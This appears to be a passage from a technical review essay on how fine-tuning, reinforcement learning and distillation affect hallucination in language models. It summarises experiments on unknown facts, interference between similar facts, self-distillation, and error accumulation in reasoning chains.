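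Training only on Unknown facts had the largest effect. Accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent at the best stopping point to 25.8 per cent after 50 passes. Over the same period, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had answered correctly every time, fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Training on MaybeKnown examples gave the highest accuracy, 43.6 per cent, compared with 40.5 per cent for HighlyKnown examples, apparently because the model needed practice with facts it only half knew.

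Gekhman and colleagues found the problem even though they updated all of the model's weights. Their result is a less direct test of the argument by Gao, Schulman and Goldberg, who predicted that a model would bluff when it did not know the answer. Gekhman and colleagues instead count wrong answers to questions that the model used to get right. Their models always gave an answer, and a bluff on an Unknown question scores zero, the same as any other failure. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to answer without drawing on what it knows, which would connect these wrong answers to bluffing. But they also say that their measure does not separate this from forgetting, and a rival explanation holds that new facts interfere with old ones in storage.

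Another experiment used a training set in which half the questions were Unknown, and replaced the answers to all of those with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Without the relabelling, the model answered every question and got 43.0 per cent right. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57 to about 22 per cent of all questions, but it also reduced correct answers from 43 to about 36 per cent, so the model was withholding some answers it could have given. With longer training, its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8 per cent, while the accuracy of the model trained without relabelling fell to 38.8 per cent.

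### Wrong answers that copy the training data

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the bluffing itself by predicting which wrong answers a model would give. Unfamiliar answers are hard to learn one by one, they reasoned, but a model can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers are like on the whole. The best it can do without using the question is

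P_unf = argmin_P Σ_i L(P, sᵢ)

where the sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the answer demonstrated in example i, and L is the loss. They call this an intelligent "blind guess". For the Victorian novels it is half London, half Edinburgh. They predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on the same guess for any new question that it found unfamiliar.

One experiment trained Llama 2 7B on two versions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with options A to D. In the first version, the answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters and the second's towards half B and half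 C, whichever letter was correct. These errors follow the pattern of answers to the unfamiliar training questions, which makes them a factual counterpart of rule overfitting.

One model was fine-tuned on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, with the unfamiliar examples relabelled "I don't know". It gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar, whereas a second model, trained on the true answers, gave more wrong answers. A third model saw "I don't know" just as often in training, but on randomly chosen questions, and its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. The first model therefore learned when to abstain because the label was attached to unfamiliar questions, not because of how often the label appeared.

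This control is also relevant to a more direct test of the mismatch argument, in which Wee and Baghdadi trained LLaMA 7B on trivia questions labelled using either the model itself or the larger LLaMA 13B. If the labelling model got a question right, the label was the correct answer, and otherwise it was "I don't know". With the larger model's labels, the 7B model gave on average 125 per cent more wrong answers to new questions than with its own, but also 11 per cent more correct ones. After five passes through the data, for instance, it abstained 1,569 fewer times, giving 861 more correct answers and 708 more wrong ones. Wee and Baghdadi regard the hypothesis as confirmed, but the larger model's labels also contained fewer abstentions, so the 7B model may just have learned to answer more often. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed a version with the same number of abstentions.

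Kang and colleagues also found that the form of the blind guess after reinforcement learning depends on the reward. They gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it abstained. So reinforcement learning stops the model from bluffing only if abstaining earns more than guessing does on average. Goldberg's scheme meets this condition, but a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else does not.

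Longer texts often have no answer key, so developers train a separate model to predict the reward. That model can have the same mismatch between its training data and what it knows. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and film plots written by GPT-3.5, which contained true statements that the reward model could not recognise as true. It gave overly high scores to texts on obscure subjects. Another reward model, trained on Llama 2 7B's own writing, did not. Ordinary imitation produced biographies in which 47 per cent of the stated facts were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53 per cent with the first reward model and 64 per cent with the second. For plots, the figures were 45, 54 and 80 per cent. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the imitation-trained model invented a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. After training with the second reward model, it described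 a series of short films with puppets, which is close to the truth, since *Sam and Friends* was a television puppet show.

### Later tests, and short chains of reasoning

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the main effect. As their model learned new facts, its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93 per cent. Accuracy did not fall when they left the new facts out.

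In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major, so that they could be certain which facts a model knew. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them in additional pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. Fine-tuning on the birth years of unknown people lowered accuracy on the birth years of known people from 54.9 to 25.2 per cent. Accuracy fell similarly for the other three attributes and in an experiment with real facts from Wikidata. The total share of unknown facts mattered less than how they were distributed. If every training example of one type of fact was unknown, even a small number did severe damage, but including a few known examples of the same type reduced it.

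They also used reasoning tasks, with worked answers of three to six short sentences. One task asks for the year of the tenth anniversary of someone's death. The demonstrated response gives the year the person died, adds ten and states the result. The table shows accuracy on questions about known people when the demonstrations for that one task used either known or unknown people.

| Task | Known people in training | Unknown people in training |
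|---|---|---|
| Tenth anniversary of a death | 67.7% | 9.1% |
| Every other letter of a person's major | 70.7% | 14.1% |
| Country of a person's university | 72.4% | 28.8% |
| Which of two people died first | 91.4% | 84.9% |

The last task is more forgiving, since a coin toss would get half of the questions right. In the anniversary task, a model that can add ten to a year has most likely gone wrong in its first sentence, by stating a false year of death, and then reasoned correctly from it. Dang and colleagues scored only the final answers, so this is an inference. The model had not lost the facts, though. When they asked it directly when these people had died, it was right 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 for the model that had trained only on known people. It still had the years but failed to use them in the one task where it had practised on people it knew nothing about.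 (The direct questions in its training had all concerned known people, which probably protected them.)

This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn to assert things without using its stored knowledge, but the habit seems to depend on wording. After training on unknown people, accuracy fell by 16.6 per cent on questions with similar wording and a different meaning, such as whether a birth year is even instead of odd, but by only 6.7 per cent on questions with the same meaning in different words. A general habit of answering without knowledge should have had a similar effect on both. Dang and colleagues also found that the affected models paid less attention to the person's name in the question, and that finishing the training with some known facts largely restored both the attention and the accuracy.

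### Long chains

Apart from Kang and colleagues' biographies and plots, all of this evidence comes from short answers or from chains of a few fixed sentences. In a long mathematical solution, the student more often lacks the ability to see why a step works than a particular fact, and no one in these studies sorted the steps of such solutions into known and unknown. Calibration may not hold in long solutions either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lost calibration in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning, and the researchers attribute this to the model's inability to predict its final answer before working it out. On grade-school problems the models were underconfident, since the most common answer was nearly always right even when only a modest share of the samples agreed on it.

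*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the argument on long chains. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved mathematics problems either unaided or with a correct solution in the prompt. Having the solution put the model in the position of the expert demonstrator. Its chains shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response, or from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

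They then fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct chains, which it had written either unaided or with the solution in view. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, fell from 54.8 per cent to 51.0 after training on the unaided chains and to 20.2 after training on the other kind. On the easier MATH-500, training on the chains written with the solution in view lowered accuracy from 92.2 to 65.5 per cent. The same model had written all the chains, and all of them ended in correct answers, so the difference must come from whether it could see the solution as it wrote, and the model trained on the second kind had learned to write as if it already had the solution.

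The chains changed in length as well as tone, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the missing expressions of doubt. When Kim and colleagues penalised words of doubt during reinforcement learning, accuracy also fell, though by less, and those responses became shorter too. In earlier work, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), the same group fine-tuned five models on their own correct chains with the expressions of doubt suppressed. All five got worse at AIME 2024, and the largest model fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent. In chemistry, however, where the training and test questions came from the same six types of problem, learning from a teacher that could see the solution made responses shorter and more accurate.

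Both papers measure accuracy and count words of doubt, but neither counts false statements. To extend Gekhman and colleagues' result to reasoning chains, researchers would have to sort the steps in the training chains by whether the student model could have produced them itself, train it on different proportions of the two kinds, and count the false steps it writes afterwards.

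## Whether new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model learns new facts in fine-tuning, it starts to miss questions it used to answer correctly, but they could not tell why. Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is that the model learns a habit of answering with or without grounds. The second is that the model has room for only so many facts, so new ones displace old ones. The third is interference, in which the model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so recording one fact also alters the others.

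Each explanation predicts a different pattern of damage. If the cause is a habit of answering, the harm should be the same whatever the unfamiliar names in the training questions look like. If the cause is a shortage of room, old facts of every kind should suffer, and the harm should increase with the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, the harm should mainly affect old facts whose subjects resemble those of the new facts.

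### Training with and without new facts

Kaplan and colleagues used four kinds of short questions, such as which country a place is in. Their training set contained 8,000 facts that the model could reliably recall before training and 8,000 that it could not recall. They tested the model on other facts of the same kinds that it could reliably recall before training. Most of their results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they repeated the main experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

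After the fall of about 15 points, the smallest model answered 78.0 per cent of the held-out questions correctly, compared with 95.8 per cent for a copy trained only on known facts. The two larger models lost 11 or 12 points. Accuracy fell more on less secure knowledge, dropping from about 64 to 43 per cent on questions that the smallest model had previously answered correctly under only some prompts.

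Leaving out the new facts did not protect all the old ones. Training on known facts alone lowered accuracy on facts the model could barely recall beforehand from about 16 per cent to 4 or 5 per cent, while the mixed training set left it at about 14 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising only easy recall makes difficult recall harder.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To separate the three explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country. They made some names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question ("Which country is X located in?"), and the model learned all the new facts in both.

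With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. The identifiers lowered it by about 4 points, and by no more than that with fewer new facts. Changing the answers made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented ones or random codes, name-like places still lowered accuracy by 38 to 41 points and identifiers by about 4.

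They also built two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal vectors for each set and those for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They then taught the model 10,000 facts from each set.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
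|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is good evidence for interference, because the similarity existed before training and the damage rose with it. It is weaker evidence against the other two explanations. A million countries, at about 8 bits each, total about 8 million bits, which is very little for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The result shows that the model was not already full, but the experiment may have been far below any capacity limit.

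The results with identifiers also rule out only a habit of answering every question without knowledge. A model could still learn to do this when a question contains an unfamiliar place name, and "Loc_fcfb46ee" looks nothing like a place name. That habit would carry over to Milan more easily from Bergadena than from an identifier, which is the pattern Kaplan and colleagues found. The results of Dang and colleagues give some support to this explanation, since their models did worst on questions worded like the ones about unknown people.

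### A memory with two answers

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, which looks up an answer by comparing vectors. Each subject x has a vector kₓ, called its key, and each answer y has a vector w_y. The score of an answer is the product of the two,

s_y(x) = w_y · kₓ

and the model gives the answer with the highest score.

A two-dimensional memory shows how a new fact can overwrite an old one. Let Milan's key be (1, 0), Italy's vector (1, 0) and Greece's vector (0, 0). For Milan, Italy scores 1 and Greece scores 0, so the answer is Italy. Bergadena's key is (0.8, 0.6), which overlaps with Milan's by 0.8. To store the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, training adds a multiple of Bergadena's key to Greece's vector and subtracts the same multiple from Italy's. If the multiple is 0.7, Greece's vector becomes (0.56, 0.42) and Italy's becomes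 (0.44, −0.42). For Milan, Greece now scores 0.56 and Italy 0.44, so the answer changes to Greece.

Bergadena now scores 0.70 for Greece and 0.10 for Italy, as intended. But Milan scores 0.56 for Greece and 0.44 for Italy, so the memory now places Milan in Greece too. If the new place had been an identifier with the key (0, 1), which doesn't overlap with Milan's key, the same training would not have changed Milan's scores.

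With many new facts, these small pushes accumulate. For an old fact h and M new facts, Kaplan and colleagues define the accumulated overlap as

S_h = Σⱼ (kⱼ · k_h)²

where the sum covers the M new subjects, and they derive approximately

P(forget h) ≈ g( m_h / (η √(S_h / d)) )

Here m_h is the margin by which the correct answer led before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely with more new facts, greater overlap or a higher learning rate, and less likely with a larger margin or more dimensions. Smaller margins would explain why less secure knowledge was damaged more.

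Taken literally, the formula does not fit all the measurements. At a similarity of 0.45, a million identifiers have an accumulated overlap of at least 200,000, while ten thousand name-like places cannot exceed 10,000 even if their keys match the old ones perfectly. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because a component common to nearly all of a model's internal vectors inflates the cosine similarities, so that the overlap that matters is much smaller. Kaplan and colleagues present the account only as a qualitative one that predicts the order of the conditions.

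It also holds the keys fixed, although they moved in the experiment. Drift, measured as one minus the cosine between a real place's vectors before and after training, reached about 11 per cent with name-like places and 5 per cent with identifiers. Similar new facts therefore probably disturb both the model's representation of Milan and the answers attached to it.

### How one update changes another answer

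Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approach the problem from a single training step. Their question is how an update on one example, x_u with the demonstrated answer y_u, changes the model's log-probabilities for another example, x_o. To a first approximation, the change is

Δ(x_o) = −η A(x_o) K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u, y_u)

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the formula by following the gradient from the loss on x_u through the parameters to the prediction on x_o. G is the gap between the model's current probabilities for x_u and the demonstrated answer. It drives the update and shrinks as the model learns the example. K measures how similar the two examples are to the model by comparing how each one's scores depend on the parameters. If they depend on different parameters, K is 0 and the update has no effect on x_o. A converts changes in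 scores into changes in log-probabilities while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1, so a gain for one answer is a loss for others. The learning rate η scales the effect, and the approximation leaves out terms of order η².

In the two-answer memory, K is the overlap between keys. Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives Italy a probability of 0.69 and Greece 0.31. The gap is therefore 0.69 for Italy and −0.69 for Greece. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.8, one update changes Milan's scores by −0.055 for Italy and +0.055 for Greece. Applying A converts these into log-probability changes of about −0.03 and +0.08. The probability of Italy for Milan falls only from 0.73 to 0.71, but thousands of similar steps can reverse the answer.

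Ren and Sutherland use the same formula to suggest how fine-tuning might cause models to make things up. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 conversational examples and tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. Rephrased versions of the demonstrated answer first became more probable and then less so. But the demonstrated answer to a *different* training question kept becoming more probable. Its probability rose both because it resembled the right answer and because the model was also trained on it with its own question. A model might therefore answer one question with a phrase or fact from the answer to another.

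Ren and Sutherland call this explanation hypothetical, and their measurements don't confirm it, because a borrowed answer can become a thousand times more probable and still be too improbable to ever appear. A more direct test would examine the wrong answers. If interference made the model misplace Milan, the model should tend to put it in the countries it learned for similar names. Kaplan and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether the errors follow this pattern.

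### Learning new facts and keeping the old

If new facts damage old ones by changing the model's probabilities for similar questions, limiting those changes should reduce the damage. Kaplan and colleagues do this with self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy as the teacher. Training then continues on all the facts, with the loss

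L = L_task + λ L_distill

L_task is the usual imitation loss. For each token, the second term compares the teacher's probabilities p with the model's current probabilities q:

L_distill = τ² Σ_y p_y log(p_y / q_y)

averaged over the tokens in the training batch. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions agree. The temperature τ sharpens both distributions when it is below 1, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5. Unlike a teacher that writes reasoning chains, this one supplies only probabilities, and it is an earlier state of the same model.

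Suppose the teacher gives Bergadena a probability of 0.6 of being in Italy, 0.3 in Spain and 0.1 in Greece, and the training answer is Greece. When λ and τ are both 1, the two terms have equal weight, and the loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and certainty in Greece: 0.55 for Greece, 0.30 for Italy and 0.15 for Spain. The model learns to answer Greece, but training no longer pushes Italy and Spain towards zero, so it has less effect on the model's answers about Milan.

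With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 90.8 per cent, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent in ordinary training. LoRA and penalties on parameter changes worked much less well, and none of these methods kept held-out accuracy above 84 per cent while the model learned the new facts. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, Kaplan and colleagues found that matching the teacher on its 76 most probable tokens was enough to keep the drop in accuracy to about 3 points. Matching it on 76 random tokens had no benefit. Preserving the probabilities of the plausible alternatives therefore apparently protects the old facts.

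When the new facts are not wanted, a simpler method is to train only the attention layers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then learned just 1 per cent of the new facts, but still picked up the question format and kept 93.1 per cent accuracy on the held-out facts. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same result as ordinary training. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the model, the versions that learned more new facts generally lost more old ones, whichever part was trained, so the protection seems to come from not learning the new facts. It may not extend to larger models. In an appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention parameters was not enough and that they had to train just one attention matrix. Their detailed figures are for the smallest model and show no such difference.

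Both methods also helped on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples, factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. But the test had only 229 questions, and the ordinary model ended just 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it started.

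### Erased facts or failed recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people to study how models store facts. The models first learned which birthplaces, universities and employers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During this plateau, the attention layers learned to pass information from a person's name to the place where the model used it. The models began to learn facts about individuals only after the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared.

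Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones. Most of the loss came within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the loss happened alongside the learning. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial loss. Extra training on people who had appeared only rarely in the earlier training caused no such sudden loss, and it raised accuracy on those people from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

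The attention patterns stayed stable, so Zucchet and colleagues trace the damage to the facts stored in the feed-forward layers. They reproduced the damage in a small network without attention that had learned 8,192 pairs of random vectors. The vectors were unrelated, but that many vectors must overlap in 64 dimensions. Limited capacity and interference are therefore not wholly separate explanations, because even unrelated facts overlap when memory is crowded.

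In Dang and colleagues' models, by contrast, attention to the name did weaken, and a few known facts largely restored accuracy. That quick recovery is hard to explain if the models had erased the old facts. Their evidence on attention is correlational, and they studied pretrained models answering questions, not small ones writing biographies, so both findings may hold. Kaplan and colleagues themselves allow that some of their model's losses may be failures of recall.

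### Facts the model never had

Kaplan and colleagues count only lost knowledge as hallucination, so their experiments cannot show whether fine-tuning teaches a model to invent answers about things it never knew, as Schulman and Goldberg predicted.

Zucchet and colleagues measured such invention and found that it began before fine-tuning. When their models started to learn facts about individuals, they also started to make confident false predictions about people absent from the training data. The models could have done better on these people by predicting each answer according to its overall frequency, as the ideal learner of the Victorian novels does with London and Edinburgh. They were less confident about these people than about those they had seen, but still too confident. Overlap between names could explain this too, if the models give an unseen person the answers they learned for people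 with similar names, but Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people influence such predictions.

Fine-tuning can still change how often a model invents facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) rewrote 3,468 training responses to remove claims that the base model, Qwen3-4B, could not recall. For each claim, another model wrote five questions, and the base model answered each one twice. The researchers kept a claim if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one.

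They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused four times, and 36.0 per cent of its claims were true. After training on the rewritten responses, it refused 252 times, and 56.2 per cent of its claims were true. This comparison favours the second model because it refused mainly on people for whom the first model made up claims, which left it with easier biographies to write. The rewriting could also turn a training response into a refusal when too little of it was left, so the model may have learned to refuse from direct examples of refusals.

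An older filtering method avoids most of this difficulty. It removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability, and the resulting model refused only three times. Of its claims, 45.1 per cent were true. The number of true claims hardly changed, from 5,061 after ordinary fine-tuning to 5,043, while the number of false ones fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100. One would expect this if ordinary fine-tuning had trained the model to make claims about facts it had not learned. If the filter had worked by protecting old facts from interference, the number of true claims should have risen.

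## Small models trained on the reasoning of larger ones

Distillation can create the problem that Gao, Schulman and Goldberg warned about, because a stronger teacher's reasoning chains can contain facts and steps that the student could not have supplied. If training on a few thousand short answers can teach a model to make things up, training on long reasoning chains might too. The evidence for this is rougher than the evidence for single facts, because most of it compares models that companies have released.

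### Released models on factual questions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made one of the broadest of these comparisons in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* They used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a test built to be hard for GPT-4, and 17,944 from TriviaQA. They left out TriviaQA's supporting documents, so the models had to answer from memory. Qwen3-32B graded the answers. They grouped the reasoning models by type of training and compared each with a counterpart that does not write long chains of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each pair, with the counterpart first.

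| Training | Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
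| | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Distillation only | Qwen2.5-14B, its DeepSeek-R1 student | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| | Qwen2.5-32B, its DeepSeek-R1 student | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B, its DeepSeek-R1 student | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B, its DeepSeek-R1 student | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
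| | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning improved on both tests. All five distilled models got worse on the average of the two tests. Four of them lost less than 3 points, and the fifth, built on Llama-3.1-8B, lost 9.6. The largest falls followed reinforcement learning without imitation first. Yao and colleagues conclude that either stage alone makes a model more prone to hallucination, but that using both in sequence generally makes it less so.

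The comparison varies both the base model and the training data, so it cannot establish that conclusion. Every developer used different data, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they trained no models themselves. Only one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, appears under two kinds of training. Distillation lowered its scores by 1.7 points on average and reinforcement learning lowered them by 4.7, but no model in the successful group started from it. Continuing to train one of the distilled students with reinforcement learning would have been a much better test of the sequence.

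The counterparts also differ in kind. Three of the four in the successful group had already been through instruction tuning, so any damage from that stage lowers both scores and doesn't show up in the comparison. In the Qwen3-32B row, both scores come from the same weights, with the reasoning chain switched off or on, so the difference measures the effect of writing a chain rather than of learning to write one. Even there, a net gain can include losses on individual questions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) finds some TriviaQA questions that Qwen3 models answer correctly without thinking but incorrectly after thinking.

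Accuracy is also an indirect measure of hallucination, since a model that declines to answer, or never finishes, scores the same as one that makes something up. Results are more consistent across tests for distillation than for the full sequence. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), models distilled from DeepSeek-R1's chains hallucinated more on three further tests, as did models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) finds that DeepSeek-R1 itself, which improved in Yao and colleagues' short-answer tests, makes more false claims than DeepSeek-V3 in long answers.

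Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, searched 58 sources available by the end of August 2026 for a study in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while everything else stayed the same. They found none, and they point out that this leaves the trade-off unproven but does not rule it out.

*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen et al., September 2026) compares copies of a 1-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Each copy trained on the same 60 billion additional tokens. One learned only to predict the next token, while the others also learned to match the probabilities of an instruction-tuned teacher. Matching the teacher improved reasoning, but factual recall was lower than after next-token training alone, whatever the teacher's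 size.

They trace this to the teacher's confidence, which was high in mathematics and low in general web text. By the time distillation began, the student had learned 67 per cent of the facts on which the teacher was most confident and only 5 per cent of those on which it was least confident. Most of the facts it still had to learn were therefore ones on which the teacher gave a weak signal, and matching that signal roughly halved the push towards the correct word. When the student followed the teacher only where the teacher was confident, reasoning was 71 per cent better than after ordinary training and recall was 1 point lower.

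This student learned to match probabilities over ordinary text rather than to imitate written chains of reasoning, and it learned facts more slowly but did not learn to invent them. The experiment makes it plausible that distillation can favour reasoning at the expense of facts, but it does not explain what DeepSeek-R1's students do when they write a chain of reasoning about something they do not know.

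### Chains that keep a mistake

To find out how reasoning models arrive at false answers, Yao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B search wrong responses for two kinds of behaviour. In flaw repetition, the model makes what look like new attempts but follows the same faulty line of thought each time. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated an invented quotation about fear until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer departs from the chain. DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain and then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues print Keppard as the correct answer, but the founder was Jelly Roll Morton, so the model was wrong twice.)

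| Share of wrong answers | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA / TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (both stages) | 5.6% / 5.8% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 17.8% / 14.7% | 4.6% / 4.3% |
| A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 student | 9.7% / 17.9% | 1.0% / 1.7% |

The distilled student repeated itself more than the GLM model but hardly ever contradicted its own chain. It is less than a quarter of the GLM model's size, which could explain the repetition. At least four fifths of its wrong answers showed neither behaviour, so repetition and contradiction don't explain most of its errors.

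Yao and colleagues suspect that poor calibration causes the errors. The calibration error of the 14-billion-parameter student was 0.127, slightly above its base model's 0.112. They also report that distillation removes information about uncertainty from a model's internal activations. However, the table supporting this claim seems to contain a mistake, because nine of its ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA.

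*Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traced individual claims through a model's chain of reasoning. It used 1,515 questions about the documents that specify internet protocols, where every claim can be checked, and sampled five responses to each. Of the 863 questions that contained false statements, the model consistently gave hallucinated answers to 484 and consistently rejected the errors in 92.

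On ordinary questions, reasoning chains that led to a false answer contained an average of 6.7 false claims, compared with 0.25 in chains that led to a correct one. They also contained more passages in which the model rechecked its work (9.3 against 4.4) and more words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" (about 26 per thousand tokens against 16). The model corrected or dropped over half of its false claims, but those that remained were enough to make the answer false. When the question itself contained an error, the model sometimes identified it but still made up facts to fit the question.

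Lu and colleagues also tried to correct chains by editing a step and letting the model continue. The model accepted 71.83 per cent of the edits, but only 22.5 per cent reversed the false answer. Edits near the start had the most influence.

Part of the difference between good and bad chains comes from how Lu and colleagues chose them, since a chain selected for its false answer will contain more false claims. They also do not compare a model before and after reasoning training, so their results don't show whether imitation made it so resistant to correction. Still, their figures help explain why expressions of doubt accompany false answers here, when Kim and colleagues found in earlier experiments that removing them harmed a model's mathematics. A model that doubts a sum can calculate it again, but if it doubts a detail of a protocol that it never learned properly, a second attempt draws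 on the same poor memory and may only produce more text in favour of the first answer.

### How errors accumulate

If each step in a chain has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that 50 steps are all correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent. With 100 steps it is 13 per cent.

A cloned model can do worse than this calculation suggests, because its mistakes take it into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Ross and Bagnell analysed the problem for robots in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the learner's probability of departing from the expert at any one step, measured in situations the expert would reach, and let T be the number of steps. The learner first departs at step t with a probability of at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers and is wrong at all T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up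 the possibilities gives an expected number of wrong steps of at most

Σₜ ε (T − t + 1) = ε T(T + 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the length. If the learner departs once in a thousand steps, the limit is about 1.3 wrong steps in a chain of 50 and about 5 in a chain of 100, so doubling the length quadruples the damage. A learner that got back on course immediately would average 0.05 and 0.1.

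The formula gives a worst case, and both it and the 36 per cent figure are too pessimistic when a model can correct itself. Suppose the model still errs at 2 per cent of steps, but once off course it has a 20 per cent chance of recovering at each further step. It will then be off course 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9 per cent, of the time. After 50 steps it has a 91 per cent chance of being on course, and that figure hardly changes after 500. The chance of making no errors in 50 steps is still 36 per cent, but the model can now make errors and still finish on course.

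Whether a small model recovers from an error depends on its kind. An arithmetic slip is visible in the written steps. A misread question or a false memory also affects the later steps and the checks, so errors are not independent and the chance of recovery may be close to zero. Recovery also depends on the training chains. Tidy textbook solutions contain no recoveries to imitate. Long chains from a reasoning model contain many, but these are recoveries from the teacher's mistakes, and a weaker student will make different ones.

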